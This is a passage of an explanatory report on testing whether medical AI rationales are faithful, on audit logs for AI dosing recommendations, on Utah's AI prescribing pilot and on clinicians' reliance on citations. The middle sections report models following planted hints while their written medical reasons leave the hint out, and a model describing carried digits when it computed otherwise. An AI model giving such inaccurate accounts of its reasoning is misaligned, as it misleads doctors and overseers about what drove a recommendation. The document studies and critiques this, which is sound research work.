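Exam questions, too, often contain more clues than the answer requires. Afolabi and colleagues' sample question describes a baby boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, and asks for the diagnosis, which is Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A doctor who couldn't see one of those clues would probably still pick it from the five options. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter. Jiang and colleagues make the same objection, that the method can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information found elsewhere.

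Written reasoning also contains a lot of repetition. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) estimates that about 46% of the reasoning in its tests could be removed without changing the answer, and 34% could be removed if the model's probabilities also had to stay nearly the same.

Overdetermination could therefore explain why correct answers score lower. Easy questions tend to have several clues that point to the same answer, and models mostly get them right. Bolla and colleagues found lower scores on easy questions. For MiniMax-M2.5, removing a concept changed the answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones.

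But a simpler explanation fits the same data. A model may change a low-confidence answer when asked again, whatever the tester removes. Wrong answers are more often low-confidence, so they would score higher even if the stated reasons were irrelevant.

Bolla and colleagues asked each question ten times without removing anything, and on average about 88% of a model's runs on a question gave its most common answer. At that rate, two runs of the same question would disagree between 12% and 24% of the time, depending on how the other answers are spread. If the removal test used the same random settings, chance alone could account for half or more of the 23.3%.

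The problem is worst for OpenBioLLM, the least consistent model. Only 73% of its runs gave the most common answer, so at least 27% of repeated answers would differ, which is close to its removal-test score of 28%. For MedGemma, chance would explain a score of only 4% to 8%, but it scored 23%, so its stated concepts probably had some influence.

The paper's worked example has the same weakness. It lists three concepts as causal, but two of them, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are conclusions that do not appear in the printed case description. If the team had nothing to remove, the answers presumably changed by chance or because the wording changed in some other way.

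The published scores can't show how much of the gap comes from overdetermination, how much from instability and how much from shortcuts. Two further runs per question would go a long way towards separating them:

| What is going on | Remove one stated reason | Remove all stated reasons | Ask again unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, each sufficient with the others | Same answer | Answer changes | Same answer |
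| A shortcut unrelated to the stated reasons | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |
| An unsure model | Often changes | Often changes | Often changes |

Overdetermination probably explains much of why correct answers score low, and instability probably explains much of why wrong answers score higher. If so, we can't infer much from the "paradox" about whether correct answers have worse rationales. The models may still be using shortcuts, because a shortcut would produce the same low scores. MedQA is also public, so a model may have memorized some of the answers.

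### Changing a fact and rereading the rationale

A tester can deal with overdetermination by checking the rationale as well as the answer. When the creatinine rises from 1.2 to 1.7, the dose should stay at 2.5 mg, but the rationale should now list three criteria as met. If it still lists two, the model wrote it without accounting for the new result.

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on four sets of medical questions. They changed a detail in each question, such as the patient's age, a negation or the severity of the disease, and recorded whether the new detail appeared in the chain of thought and whether the answer changed. In one question about preventing mountain sickness, they replaced "acute" with "chronic", but Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same drug as its answer.

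Across the models whose reasoning the team could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change in 72.9% of cases. The unchanged answers are mostly not a fault, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them. The evidence against the models is that their reasoning ignored the new detail, though some of these omissions are harmless too. For example, a good rationale can leave out the patient's sex if it has no bearing on which antibiotic to use.

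The mountain sickness case is harder to excuse because the chain contains a false statement about the question. A fixed-field rationale would reveal more of these errors, since the model would have to fill in the age, weight and creatinine whether or not they change the dose.

Two other results support the doubts raised in the paper. Accuracy stayed about the same when the model continued from a damaged chain of thought, and asking for a chain of thought did not improve accuracy in the first place. In the damage test, though, the model could still see the original question and work out the answer again.

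Meditron-7B looked much better than the other models, with only 26% of the changes leaving both the chain and the answer unaffected. It also had the lowest accuracy, 24%, which is about what guessing would give on questions with four options. A model that guesses will often change its answer, so its good score is probably another effect of instability.

### Hints that the rationale leaves out

In a hint test, by contrast, the tester adds something that should not affect the answer, checks whether the answer changes, and then checks whether the addition appears in the rationale. Overdetermination is not a problem here, because the tester counts only cases in which the answer changed.

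Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a particular option was correct. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT in 74% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their reasons, while Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases with a wrong hint. Software searched for these mentions by their wording, so it may have missed subtle ones. A more indirect cue, example questions whose correct answer was always option B, had almost no effect.

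The high rate of compliance is not so surprising, because the hint was very blunt and models learn in training to take what the user tells them seriously. The models' failure to mention the hint is a larger problem for a trace, because they gave medical reasons for an answer that, in most cases, they would not have chosen without it.

The hospital can run a realistic version of this test with the 84-year-old who weighs 75 kg and should get 5 mg. It adds a sentence to the notes, such as "the consultant usually gives 2.5 mg at this age", and asks the model for the dose. If the model switches to 2.5 mg and its rationale mentions only frailty and bleeding risk, the rationale has left out the reason for the switch. A doctor who knew that reason could decide whether to follow the consultant's habit or the label.

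Claude mentioned the hint far more often than the other two models but followed it about as often as they did, so mentioning the hint doesn't make the advice safe.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Results like these have led to a dispute about whether a chain of thought can count as an explanation at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it can't do so without further checks. For them, a faithful chain has to meet four conditions:

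- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the answer. If someone could reverse a step and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer depends on the written reasoning, and the model did not settle it beforehand on other grounds.
- **Completeness.** The chain includes every important cause, though not every detail of the computation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning follows the standards of its field. The paper treats this condition less strictly, since a model may really have reasoned badly.

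A model's written rationale can fail to match how it reached its answer. In one hint test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another study, researchers examined the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying digits, as taught in school.

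Barez and colleagues think the cause is partly how these models work. A model computes many things in parallel and often has several routes to the same answer, but a chain of thought is a single sequence of text that can describe only some of those routes. They also worry that researchers ignore the problem. They judged that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers that used chain of thought relied on it as a true account of the model's reasoning.

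The apixaban case is a problem for the condition of causal relevance. If a patient meets all three criteria, reversing any one of them leaves the dose the same, so none of them would count as relevant. Barez and colleagues discuss redundant routes at length but treat them as a source of unfaithfulness. It seems more accurate to call a rationale faithful if it names all three criteria and makes clear that two are enough.

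*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies to an earlier version of the paper and argues that hint tests count incomplete explanations as false. Any short account leaves things out, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe reasoning the model used.

They tested this on general-knowledge and science questions, mostly with small open models. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the chains were unfaithful. They then took those chains and applied other tests:

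- They replaced the whole chain with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in over 20% of cases, and in one setting 60%, so those chains had affected the answer.
- They asked the same question many times. With a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, Gemma 3 4B had a roughly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. With hints hidden in formatting or metadata, the small models hardly improved with more attempts.
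- They measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the chain, using a method called causal mediation analysis.

The last test compares two effects on the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = P(with hint, original chain) − P(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = P(no hint, hinted chain) − P(no hint, original chain)

The "hinted chain" is the one the model wrote with the hint in its prompt, and it does not mention the hint. If pasting this chain into a prompt without the hint still pushes the model towards the hinted answer, the chain must carry some of the hint's influence. For the professor's hint, this indirect effect was clearly above zero for all the small models on all the tasks.

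This is good evidence that the chains affected the answers, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to read one. Suppose the consultant's remark leads the model to write a paragraph about frailty, and that paragraph leads it to recommend 2.5 mg. The indirect effect would be large, but the doctor would not know that the remark had influenced the dose. It also helps the doctor little that one in 16 rationales might have mentioned the consultant, because the doctor sees only one. The hospital could, however, use repeated sampling before it adopts the system to find out which influences the rationales tend to omit.

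Another weakness is that Zaman and Srivastava used an unreliable language model to detect mentions of the hint. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of those that existed. They repeated two of the tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the conclusions held.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava do not claim that every chain is faithful, and they recommend combining several tests. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but they consider any notable amount of it dangerous. They also accept that a model may need its written steps to reach the answer on hard problems.

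For medical advice, whether an omission matters depends on what is missing. A rationale for 2.5 mg can leave out the arithmetic of comparing 57 with 60, but it has to include a remark that changed the dose, because the doctor might have rejected that reason. Barez and colleagues have the better case on this point, and calling such a rationale "incomplete" does not make it safer to rely on.

### Looking inside the model

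All the tests so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its activations can also investigate whether the concepts in a rationale contribute to the answer.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a test of this on general questions. The test looks for internal features (patterns of activation that tend to stand for a concept) that are active both when the model answers and when it writes its reasoning. Removing the shared features lowered the probability of the answer. Restoring only those features, with everything else set to zero, returned the probability to its original level or sometimes slightly above it. So the reasoning and the answer drew on the same concepts, at least in those cases. The reasoning may still have contained other concepts that had no effect on the answer.

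When Jiang and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2026, they found no clinical study that traced causes through a model's internal representations or compared its hidden reasoning with its written reasoning. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports finding readable clinical features inside Google's Gemma 2 models, such as one that responds to statements about how specific a diagnostic test is. Features like these could help test whether a rationale is true to the model, but the paper does not run such a test.

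The tests on written rationales also used older models than those hospitals can now buy. The newest commercial systems in the three medical studies date from 2025. Stronger models may describe their reasons more accurately or only more convincingly, and Barez and colleagues report evidence for both. A hospital can test any model it is considering itself, by running the eight versions of the apixaban case and the consultant's hint, without access to the weights or the hidden chain of thought.

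## Keeping an audit log that can reconstruct a recommendation

Tests before purchase show how a model tends to choose doses. If the 84-year-old has a serious bleed three months after starting apixaban, the hospital also has to find out what happened on the morning the model recommended the dose, which requires an audit log written at the time.

### What to record

The log should contain whatever could have changed the dose and whatever the doctor could have noticed.

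| Item | Entry for the apixaban case | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data as the model received them | Age 84; weight 57 kg; creatinine 1.2 mg/dL; dates of both measurements | Whether the chart was wrong, or has changed since |
| Full prompt | The hospital's instructions, the passages and the question, word for word | Whether an instruction favoured the lower dose |
| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature and seed | Which model to rerun, and how |
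| Collection version | That day's snapshot, with the April 2025 label | Whether the label was current |
| Passages retrieved and rejected | Dosing section kept, interactions section dropped | Whether the search or the selection lost a warning |
| Tool calls | Any dose calculator the model used, with its inputs and result | Whether the model or the calculator made the error |
| Output | The complete text | What the model recommended |
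| Warnings | "No current medication list" | Whether the software noticed the gap |
| What the doctor saw and did | Warning folded under a link; dose accepted after 40 seconds | Whether the doctor had a fair chance to catch an error |
| Later corrections | A corrected weight, or a new medication list | When the hospital learned of a mistake |

Temperature is a setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. The seed is the number that starts its random choices.

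The software has to copy the patient data into the log, because a link to the chart will show whatever the chart contains when someone opens it. Suppose a nurse typed 57 kg for a patient who weighs 75 kg, then corrected the entry the next day. An investigator who saw only the corrected chart would conclude that the model had wrongly halved the dose, even though the dose was right for the weight the model received.

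Rejected passages are easy to leave out of a log, but engineers can use them to work out what to fix. If the search never found the section on interacting drugs, they need to improve the search. If a reranker dropped it, they need to keep more passages.

A short record of the recommendation might look like this:

```
record:      1
time:        2026-10-14 10:02:11
patient:     internal code 48213
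data seen:   age 84; weight 57 kg (2 Oct); creatinine 1.2 mg/dL (13 Oct)
missing:     medication list
model:       exact vendor version; temperature 0; seed 7
prompt:      full text in restricted store, file 9f2
collection:  snapshot of 2026-10-14
kept:        apixaban label (April 2025), section 2.1
rejected:    apixaban label (April 2025), section 7, drug interactions
tools:       none
output:      apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily (full text in file 9f3)
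warning:     no medication list; folded under a link
```

The doctor's decision goes into a second record because it happens later. If the vendor supplies a summary of the model's reasoning, the hospital can store it too and label it as text the model produced, since the summary may not describe how the model arrived at the dose.

Storage is cheap enough to keep all of this. At 20 kilobytes per case, 1,000 cases a day would take up about 7 gigabytes a year.

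### What hospitals keep now

Hospital record systems commonly log who opened which chart and when. Such a log could show that the doctor opened the chart at 10:01, but not which passage or patient weight the model received a minute later.

Noori, Kohane and Zitnik (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, argue that health care has no standard way to record how, when, by whom and for whom AI models are used. This makes it harder to detect harm or gradual changes in the data a model receives. They propose a protocol called MedLog, modelled on syslog, a simple format that many computer systems use to record critical events. MedLog would record each time a model interacts with a person, exchanges data with another program or acts alone.

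Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) give an invented example in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*. A health system uses a model to draft visit notes, and months later its safety office notices delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. To investigate, the office needs to know which model version and prompt template were active, and how often doctors accepted drafts with few changes. According to the paper, in many real organisations these details are scattered across vendor documents, record-system settings, developers' tools and email threads.

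Neither paper reports how many hospitals could reconstruct a recommendation. A hospital can test its own ability by picking a recommendation from three months ago and asking its staff to reconstruct it from the records they have.

### Formats for health data

The vendor, the pharmacy and the record system will each hold part of the story, and a shared format makes the parts easier to join. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health data, has two suitable record types:

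- AuditEvent describes an event, including who did what to which record, when, and whether it succeeded. For example, the dosing software read the creatinine result at 10:02.
- Provenance describes how a piece of data came about. Attached to the apixaban prescription, it could name the dosing software, the doctor who accepted the dose and the chart entries behind it.

The system that creates the prescription usually writes the Provenance record, while the system that answers a request for data often writes the AuditEvent. An investigator can therefore compare records made by two different systems.

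FHIR's Provenance builds on PROV, a general standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV distinguishes entities (such as the label passage and the recommendation), activities (such as one run of the model) and agents (such as the doctor or the vendor), and defines standard relations between them. For example, the run "used" the passage, the recommendation "was generated by" the run, and the run "was associated with" the doctor who requested it.

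PROV also has the relation "was derived from", which does not follow automatically when an activity uses one thing and generates another. This distinction is useful for language models. The hospital knows that the passage was in the prompt, so it can record "used". If it also recorded that the dose "was derived from" the passage, it would be claiming that the passage shaped the dose, which the log alone can't establish.

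Neither format has a built-in field for a model's temperature or for the passages the model never received, so the hospital would have to record these in extensions or in a separate linked file.

### Making changes visible

An investigator also needs some assurance that nobody has edited the log since the event. A common method is a hash chain. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a chain, each record's fingerprint also covers the previous one:

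fingerprint 2 = SHA-256(record 2 + fingerprint 1)

Take the patient whose weight the nurse typed as 57 kg instead of 75. The log would contain three records, shown here with invented fingerprints of four characters (real ones have 64):

| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 October, 10:02: model receives weight 57 kg, recommends 2.5 mg | GENESIS | a41c |
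| 2 | 14 October, 10:03: doctor accepts 2.5 mg | a41c | 7be0 |
| 3 | 15 October, 09:20: nurse corrects weight to 75 kg | 7be0 | d592 |

The nurse's correction is added as a new record, which leaves the original unchanged. Suppose nobody acts on the correction, and the patient stays on half the labelled dose and later has a stroke. Someone then changes the weight in record 1 to 75 kg to make the model look responsible. The altered text no longer produces the fingerprint a41c. If the person replaces that fingerprint too, the new one doesn't match the copy in record 2.

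A more careful person could recompute every later fingerprint, since SHA-256 requires no secret key. Deleting record 3, the evidence that the hospital knew the true weight, would be even simpler, because records 1 and 2 would still form a valid chain.

The remedy for both is to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside the hospital's control:

| What happens | Chain alone | Chain with d592 stored outside |
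|---|---|---|
| Someone edits record 1 and nothing else | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone deletes record 2 | Exposed | Exposed |
| Someone deletes record 3 | Missed | Exposed |
| Someone edits record 1 and recomputes the rest | Missed | Exposed |
| The nurse types the wrong weight at the start | Missed | Missed |
| The software never logs the recommendation | Missed | Missed |

An outside copy protects only the records that existed when the hospital sent it, so a nightly copy leaves up to a day's records unprotected.

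Ojewale and colleagues use a chain of this kind and write that auditors can replay it to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. However, auditors can detect records missing from the end only if they have an outside reference to check the chain against. The paper mentions external timestamping as a way to strengthen the log, but its sample software relies on the chain alone.

The hospital needs a different check to find missing events. It could compare the number of records in the log with the number of model calls on the vendor's bill, or with the number of doses that doctors accepted in the prescribing system. To catch a wrong patient weight, staff need to check it at the bedside.

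### Logging changes to the system

Ojewale and colleagues want organisations to log a model's whole history, including its training data, evaluations, release and later changes, because even a complete record of one patient's case will not show that someone changed the system the week before. In their design, small pieces of software log an event whenever the model version, prompt template or search settings change. People log their decisions, such as approving a release or waiving a requirement, with a name and a reason. Every event carries the same identifiers, so an investigator can list everything logged about one system in date order.

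Suppose the share of apixaban patients over 80 who get the 2.5 mg dose rises from 20% to 35% in March. The system's history might show that someone added "be cautious with frail patients" to the prompt on 2 March, and who approved the change. The change would be worth investigating as a cause, though the hospital might also have admitted sicker patients that month.

The team wrote a small open-source library to demonstrate the idea. It adds logging to common training and serving software with a few lines of code. For live requests, it stores only fingerprints of the question and answer, some technical details and an optional short preview. A hospital could not reconstruct the apixaban case from these records. The design allows them to point to a fuller log under stricter access, but the hospital would need to build that log. The team has not tested whether auditors can solve a real case with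 the trail and leaves that to future research.

### Would a blockchain be better?

A blockchain is a chain of fingerprints copied across several computers, which follow a procedure for agreeing on each new entry. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, February 2026) proposes a permissioned blockchain, in which only approved institutions take part. Patient data would stay in the hospital's own storage, and only a fingerprint of each log entry would go onto the blockchain.

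A blockchain log stops the hospital from quietly deleting the nurse's correction if several independent organisations hold copies, but it adds very little if the hospital runs all the computers itself. An ordinary append-only store, which accepts new records but no changes, gives nearly the same protection if the hospital sends the log's latest cryptographic fingerprint to an outside party every hour.

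Like a simple chain, a blockchain can't detect entries that were wrong when they were logged or events that were never logged. If the hospital deletes its own copy of the patient data, the ledger will prove that a record existed on 14 October but can't recover what was in it.

A shared ledger makes more sense when organisations that distrust each other have to write to the same log, such as a hospital and a vendor that might disagree about which model version was running. Even then, a neutral party could keep an ordinary log for both. For one hospital's dosing tool, an append-only store with outside copies is better because it is cheaper and simpler to run.

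Alu and Oluwadare state that they have not built or tested anything. They choose a permissioned ledger partly for its sub-second speed, but a slower ledger would not have to delay the dose, because the software can show it to the doctor before writing the entry.

The paper's example is a patient with suspected sepsis in an emergency department. The clinician asks about fluids, and the system retrieves an international guideline, recommends 30 mL/kg, and logs the question, the passage and a fingerprint of the reasoning. The paper's sample screen labels this a strong recommendation based on low-quality evidence, but the 2021 guideline it cites rates the recommendation as weak. A log would preserve that label without showing that it is wrong. The paper says this audit trail would satisfy the FDA's transparency guidelines. But the agency's decision-support guidance treats software for urgent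 decisions as a device regardless of what it displays, so a good log would not exempt the software from device regulation.

The sample log entry lists the time, user, question, retrieved documents, reasoning and output. It has no field for the model version or for what the clinician did. The planned evaluation covers citation quality, speed, usability, trust and decision quality. A test of whether an investigator can reconstruct a case from the log would be worth adding.

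### Why a rerun may give a different dose

Alu and Oluwadare write that a regulator could "replay" the audit record, meaning read back what the system saved. This works whenever the record is complete. Running the model again, however, can produce a different dose even with a perfect log.

One reason is sampling. Suppose the model recommends 5 mg in 90% of runs for the 75 kg patient and 2.5 mg in the other 10%, and this patient got 2.5 mg. If the hospital reruns the case five times, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing the wrong dose. It would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. An engineer who reran the case twice and got 5 mg both times might wrongly conclude that the log was false.

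Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software always pick the likeliest token, but small numerical differences remain. Computers round after each addition, so the order matters:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A vendor's server handles many customers' requests together, and the way it groups them can change the order in which the model adds numbers. The effect is tiny unless two tokens are almost equally likely, in which case the model may write a different word and everything after it can change too.

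The model may also no longer be available. Vendors retire old versions, and by the time of the investigation a general product name may refer to a newer model. A hospital that runs a model with downloadable weights can archive those weights. A hospital that buys access from a vendor can ask for notice before each retirement and rerun open cases before the model is withdrawn.

Changes in the document collection are the easiest to handle. If the log contains the full prompt, the hospital can give the model the same passages again without repeating the search. Repeating the search requires a snapshot of the whole collection, including the documents that the search did not return.

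If a rerun gives the 84-year-old the same dose, the investigator still can't tell whether the model followed the label or the habit of halving the dose for old patients. The investigator can learn more by changing the weight in the stored prompt to 75 kg and running the case many times. The results show how the model tends to respond, which is good evidence about the original answer but doesn't prove what caused it.

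### Events and causes

Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trails offer "chronological and structural traceability but not causal explanation". In the apixaban case, the log can show that the label's dosing section was in the prompt at 10:02, that the model then produced 2.5 mg and that the doctor accepted it 40 seconds later. It can't show whether the dosing section led the model to 2.5 mg or why the doctor accepted the dose. The doctor may have checked the label on another screen or been in a hurry.

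Alu and Oluwadare say their log records the exact steps of the reasoning engine. For a language model, those steps are a written rationale, which may not reflect how the model actually reached its recommendation.

The sequence of events is enough for many purposes. If the log shows that the software dropped the passage on interacting drugs and the patient was taking ketoconazole, the hospital can fix the selection step without knowing exactly how the model arrived at 2.5 mg.

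### Privacy, retention and lawsuits

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a recommendation contains much of the sensitive information in the patient's chart. Ojewale and colleagues advise organisations to minimise personal content and to prefer metadata (such as the time and the model version) over raw text. But an investigator can't reconstruct the apixaban dose from metadata. A reasonable compromise is to let many staff search the metadata, but to keep the full text in a restricted store and log everyone who opens it.

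Alu and Oluwadare propose protecting privacy by logging patient data as fingerprints, but when a fingerprint is made from only a few numbers, those numbers are easy to guess. With ages from 18 to 110, weights from 30 to 200 kg and creatinine from 0.3 to 15.0 mg/dL in steps of 0.1, there are about 2.4 million combinations. A laptop could try them all in seconds and find the one that matches. Mixing a secret key into each fingerprint prevents this, as long as the hospital protects the key.

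Privacy law may also require the hospital to delete some data, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. One solution is to encrypt each patient's text with a separate key and compute the chain from the encrypted text. When the hospital destroys the key, the text becomes unreadable but the chain can still be verified.

The log has to last as long as someone might need it. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum is too short for many complaints. The US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires hospitals to keep certain compliance documents for six years, though it is unclear whether these include raw system logs. Keeping the log for as long as the medical record it relates to is a sensible default, since a court or a patient may ask for both together.

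In a US lawsuit, the patient's lawyers can usually demand relevant records, normally including the log. It might show that the doctor accepted the dose within seconds and never opened the label, or it might protect the doctor by showing that the screen hid the warning about the missing medication list. Logging less to avoid creating damaging evidence is risky, because a hospital without a log can't show that its software worked properly. A hospital that deletes records after it has reason to expect a claim may also face penalties in court.

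Logging how long each doctor spends on a screen also records how staff work. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not become a pretext for surveilling workers. If managers used the 40 seconds in the apixaban record to rank doctors, doctors would soon learn to leave the screen open longer.

### Reviewing prescriptions after the fact in Utah

A log is also useful before anyone complains, because doctors can review the recorded cases for errors. Utah is testing this with software that prescribes on its own. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the state approved an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. According to Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, review by doctors then loosens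 in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

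The agreement target is a fairly loose test at this scale. If the state applied it to 100 prescriptions, a system with a long-run agreement rate of 92% with doctors would still have about an 18% chance of agreeing on at least 95.

The state's 12-month contract with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), gives the company reasons to keep good records. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the system's outputs, and it may not sell user data. It may share individual cases with outside auditors for validation, but only after removing anything that identifies the patient. HIPAA's list of identifiers includes full-face photographs, so an auditor might have to judge an acne prescription from cropped images.

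The public will see much less than the auditors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* describes quarterly data reports to the state, along with a public report that should give at least the pilot's current phase and the dates when it changed phases.

Reviewing every case within a week is probably adequate for acne, because a poor first choice of treatment rarely does lasting harm in a few days. But a patient on the wrong dose of apixaban could have a stroke or a serious bleed within a week. The third stage's rule about side effects would also work less well for apixaban, because a patient on half the proper dose may notice nothing until a clot forms.

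### How many errors a sample can catch

Suppose a system writes 500 prescriptions in a month and 1% of them are wrong. A 10% sample contains 50 cases. If errors occur independently, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ = 39%

So in about three months out of five, the reviewing doctor would see no errors at all. The chance for other error rates and sample sizes is:

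| True error rate | 50 cases | 100 cases | 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |

At 50 cases a month, reviewing 300 takes six months. By then the system would have written 3,000 prescriptions, about 30 of them wrong. Finding no errors in a month's sample of 50 is weak reassurance too, since that result is compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%.

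These figures also hold only if the doctor recognises every error in the sample. If the doctor recognises 80% of them, the chance of finding at least one error in 50 cases falls from 39% to 33%.

When a program can recognise an error, checking every record works better than random sampling. Because the apixaban log stores age, weight and creatinine as separate fields, software can apply the label's rule to each record and list every patient who got 2.5 mg while meeting fewer than two criteria. If there were 20 such patients in a month, the program would list them all, while a 10% random sample would include about two. Doctors could then spend their review time on cases that no rule settles, such as whether a patient who keeps falling should take an anticoagulant at all.

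## How clinicians use citations and explanations, and whether explanation is needed

A trace can improve a prescription only if the doctor reads it and draws the right conclusion. Suppose the dosing software wrongly recommends 2.5 mg of apixaban for the 84-year-old who weighs 75 kg. The doctor may accept the dose even if the screen shows everything needed to catch the error.

### How often people open the sources

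Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that between January 2024 and June 2026, about 950,000 US clinicians sent 270 million queries to OpenEvidence, whose answers include numbered references.

There is much less evidence on how often clinicians open the references. NBC News' *Most U.S. doctors are quietly using this AI tool* draws on interviews with more than two dozen doctors, administrators, students and others. According to Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says*, most of the doctors told NBC that they click on the sources only when a result is unexpected. Checking only unexpected results saves time, but it doesn't catch errors that the doctor would also make. Few doctors would be surprised by 2.5 mg for an 84-year-old, for example, since many already prescribe it to patients who don't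 qualify for it.

Doctors also consult the tool on questions outside their own field, where they are least able to judge the answer. A French-language summary of the Harvard study, *OpenEvidence* (2026), puts the share of these questions at 35% to 88%, depending on the specialty. It also reports that three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) directly measured how often members of the general public checked citations. In the experiment, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer. Participants saw zero, one or five citations at random, and some of the citations belonged to other people's questions. They used the mouse to check a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), even though hovering over a citation revealed its web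 address.

Citations raised participants' trust in ChatGPT's answers, even when the citations were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Even the relevant citations could not have shaped the answers, because the software found them by searching the web for text that ChatGPT had already written.

### Citations beside right and wrong answers

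Doctors read more carefully when a study requires it, but that doesn't fully protect them from relying on wrong answers. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system, with the passages it cited. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could change their own.

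Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one passage supported CORA:

| Situation | What the physician did | Saw support | Saw no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | Switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | Kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

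When physicians saw support, switching was usually the right choice, because CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements (84%). When they saw no support, keeping their own answer preserved 23 correct answers but also left 33 wrong ones unchanged.

The 35% figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 53%. It also doesn't show that the citations caused physicians to abandon correct answers. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who was already unsure might have been more likely both to think the citations supported CORA's answer and to switch to it. The study also had no group without citations, so some of the overall gain may have come from thinking about the question again.

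An outdated source can fully support a false statement, as the old apixaban label does for andexanet alfa, so Chanda and colleagues go too far when they argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. But they are probably right that physicians often mistook a passage on the right topic for proof. A doctor treating the 75 kg patient could easily make the same mistake with the label's passage on hip replacement.

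The physicians had more help than most doctors would, because they had to look at every passage and software had highlighted the relevant sentences. But they couldn't see the titles of the sources, which might have helped them recognise unsuitable sources.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, a clinician follows wrong advice despite having contradictory information, such as the patient's weight of 75 kg. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, for example by not asking about ketoconazole.

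The bias can be strong even without a citation or an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists.

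Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared wrong advice with error-free advice among physicians who were trained in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. Patel, who writes a newsletter on health care innovation, reports that the control group scored 84.9% and the group exposed to errors scored about 14 points lower. The result suggests that telling doctors to be careful is not enough, though a comparison of test scores can't show that the cause is neurobiological, as Patel claims.

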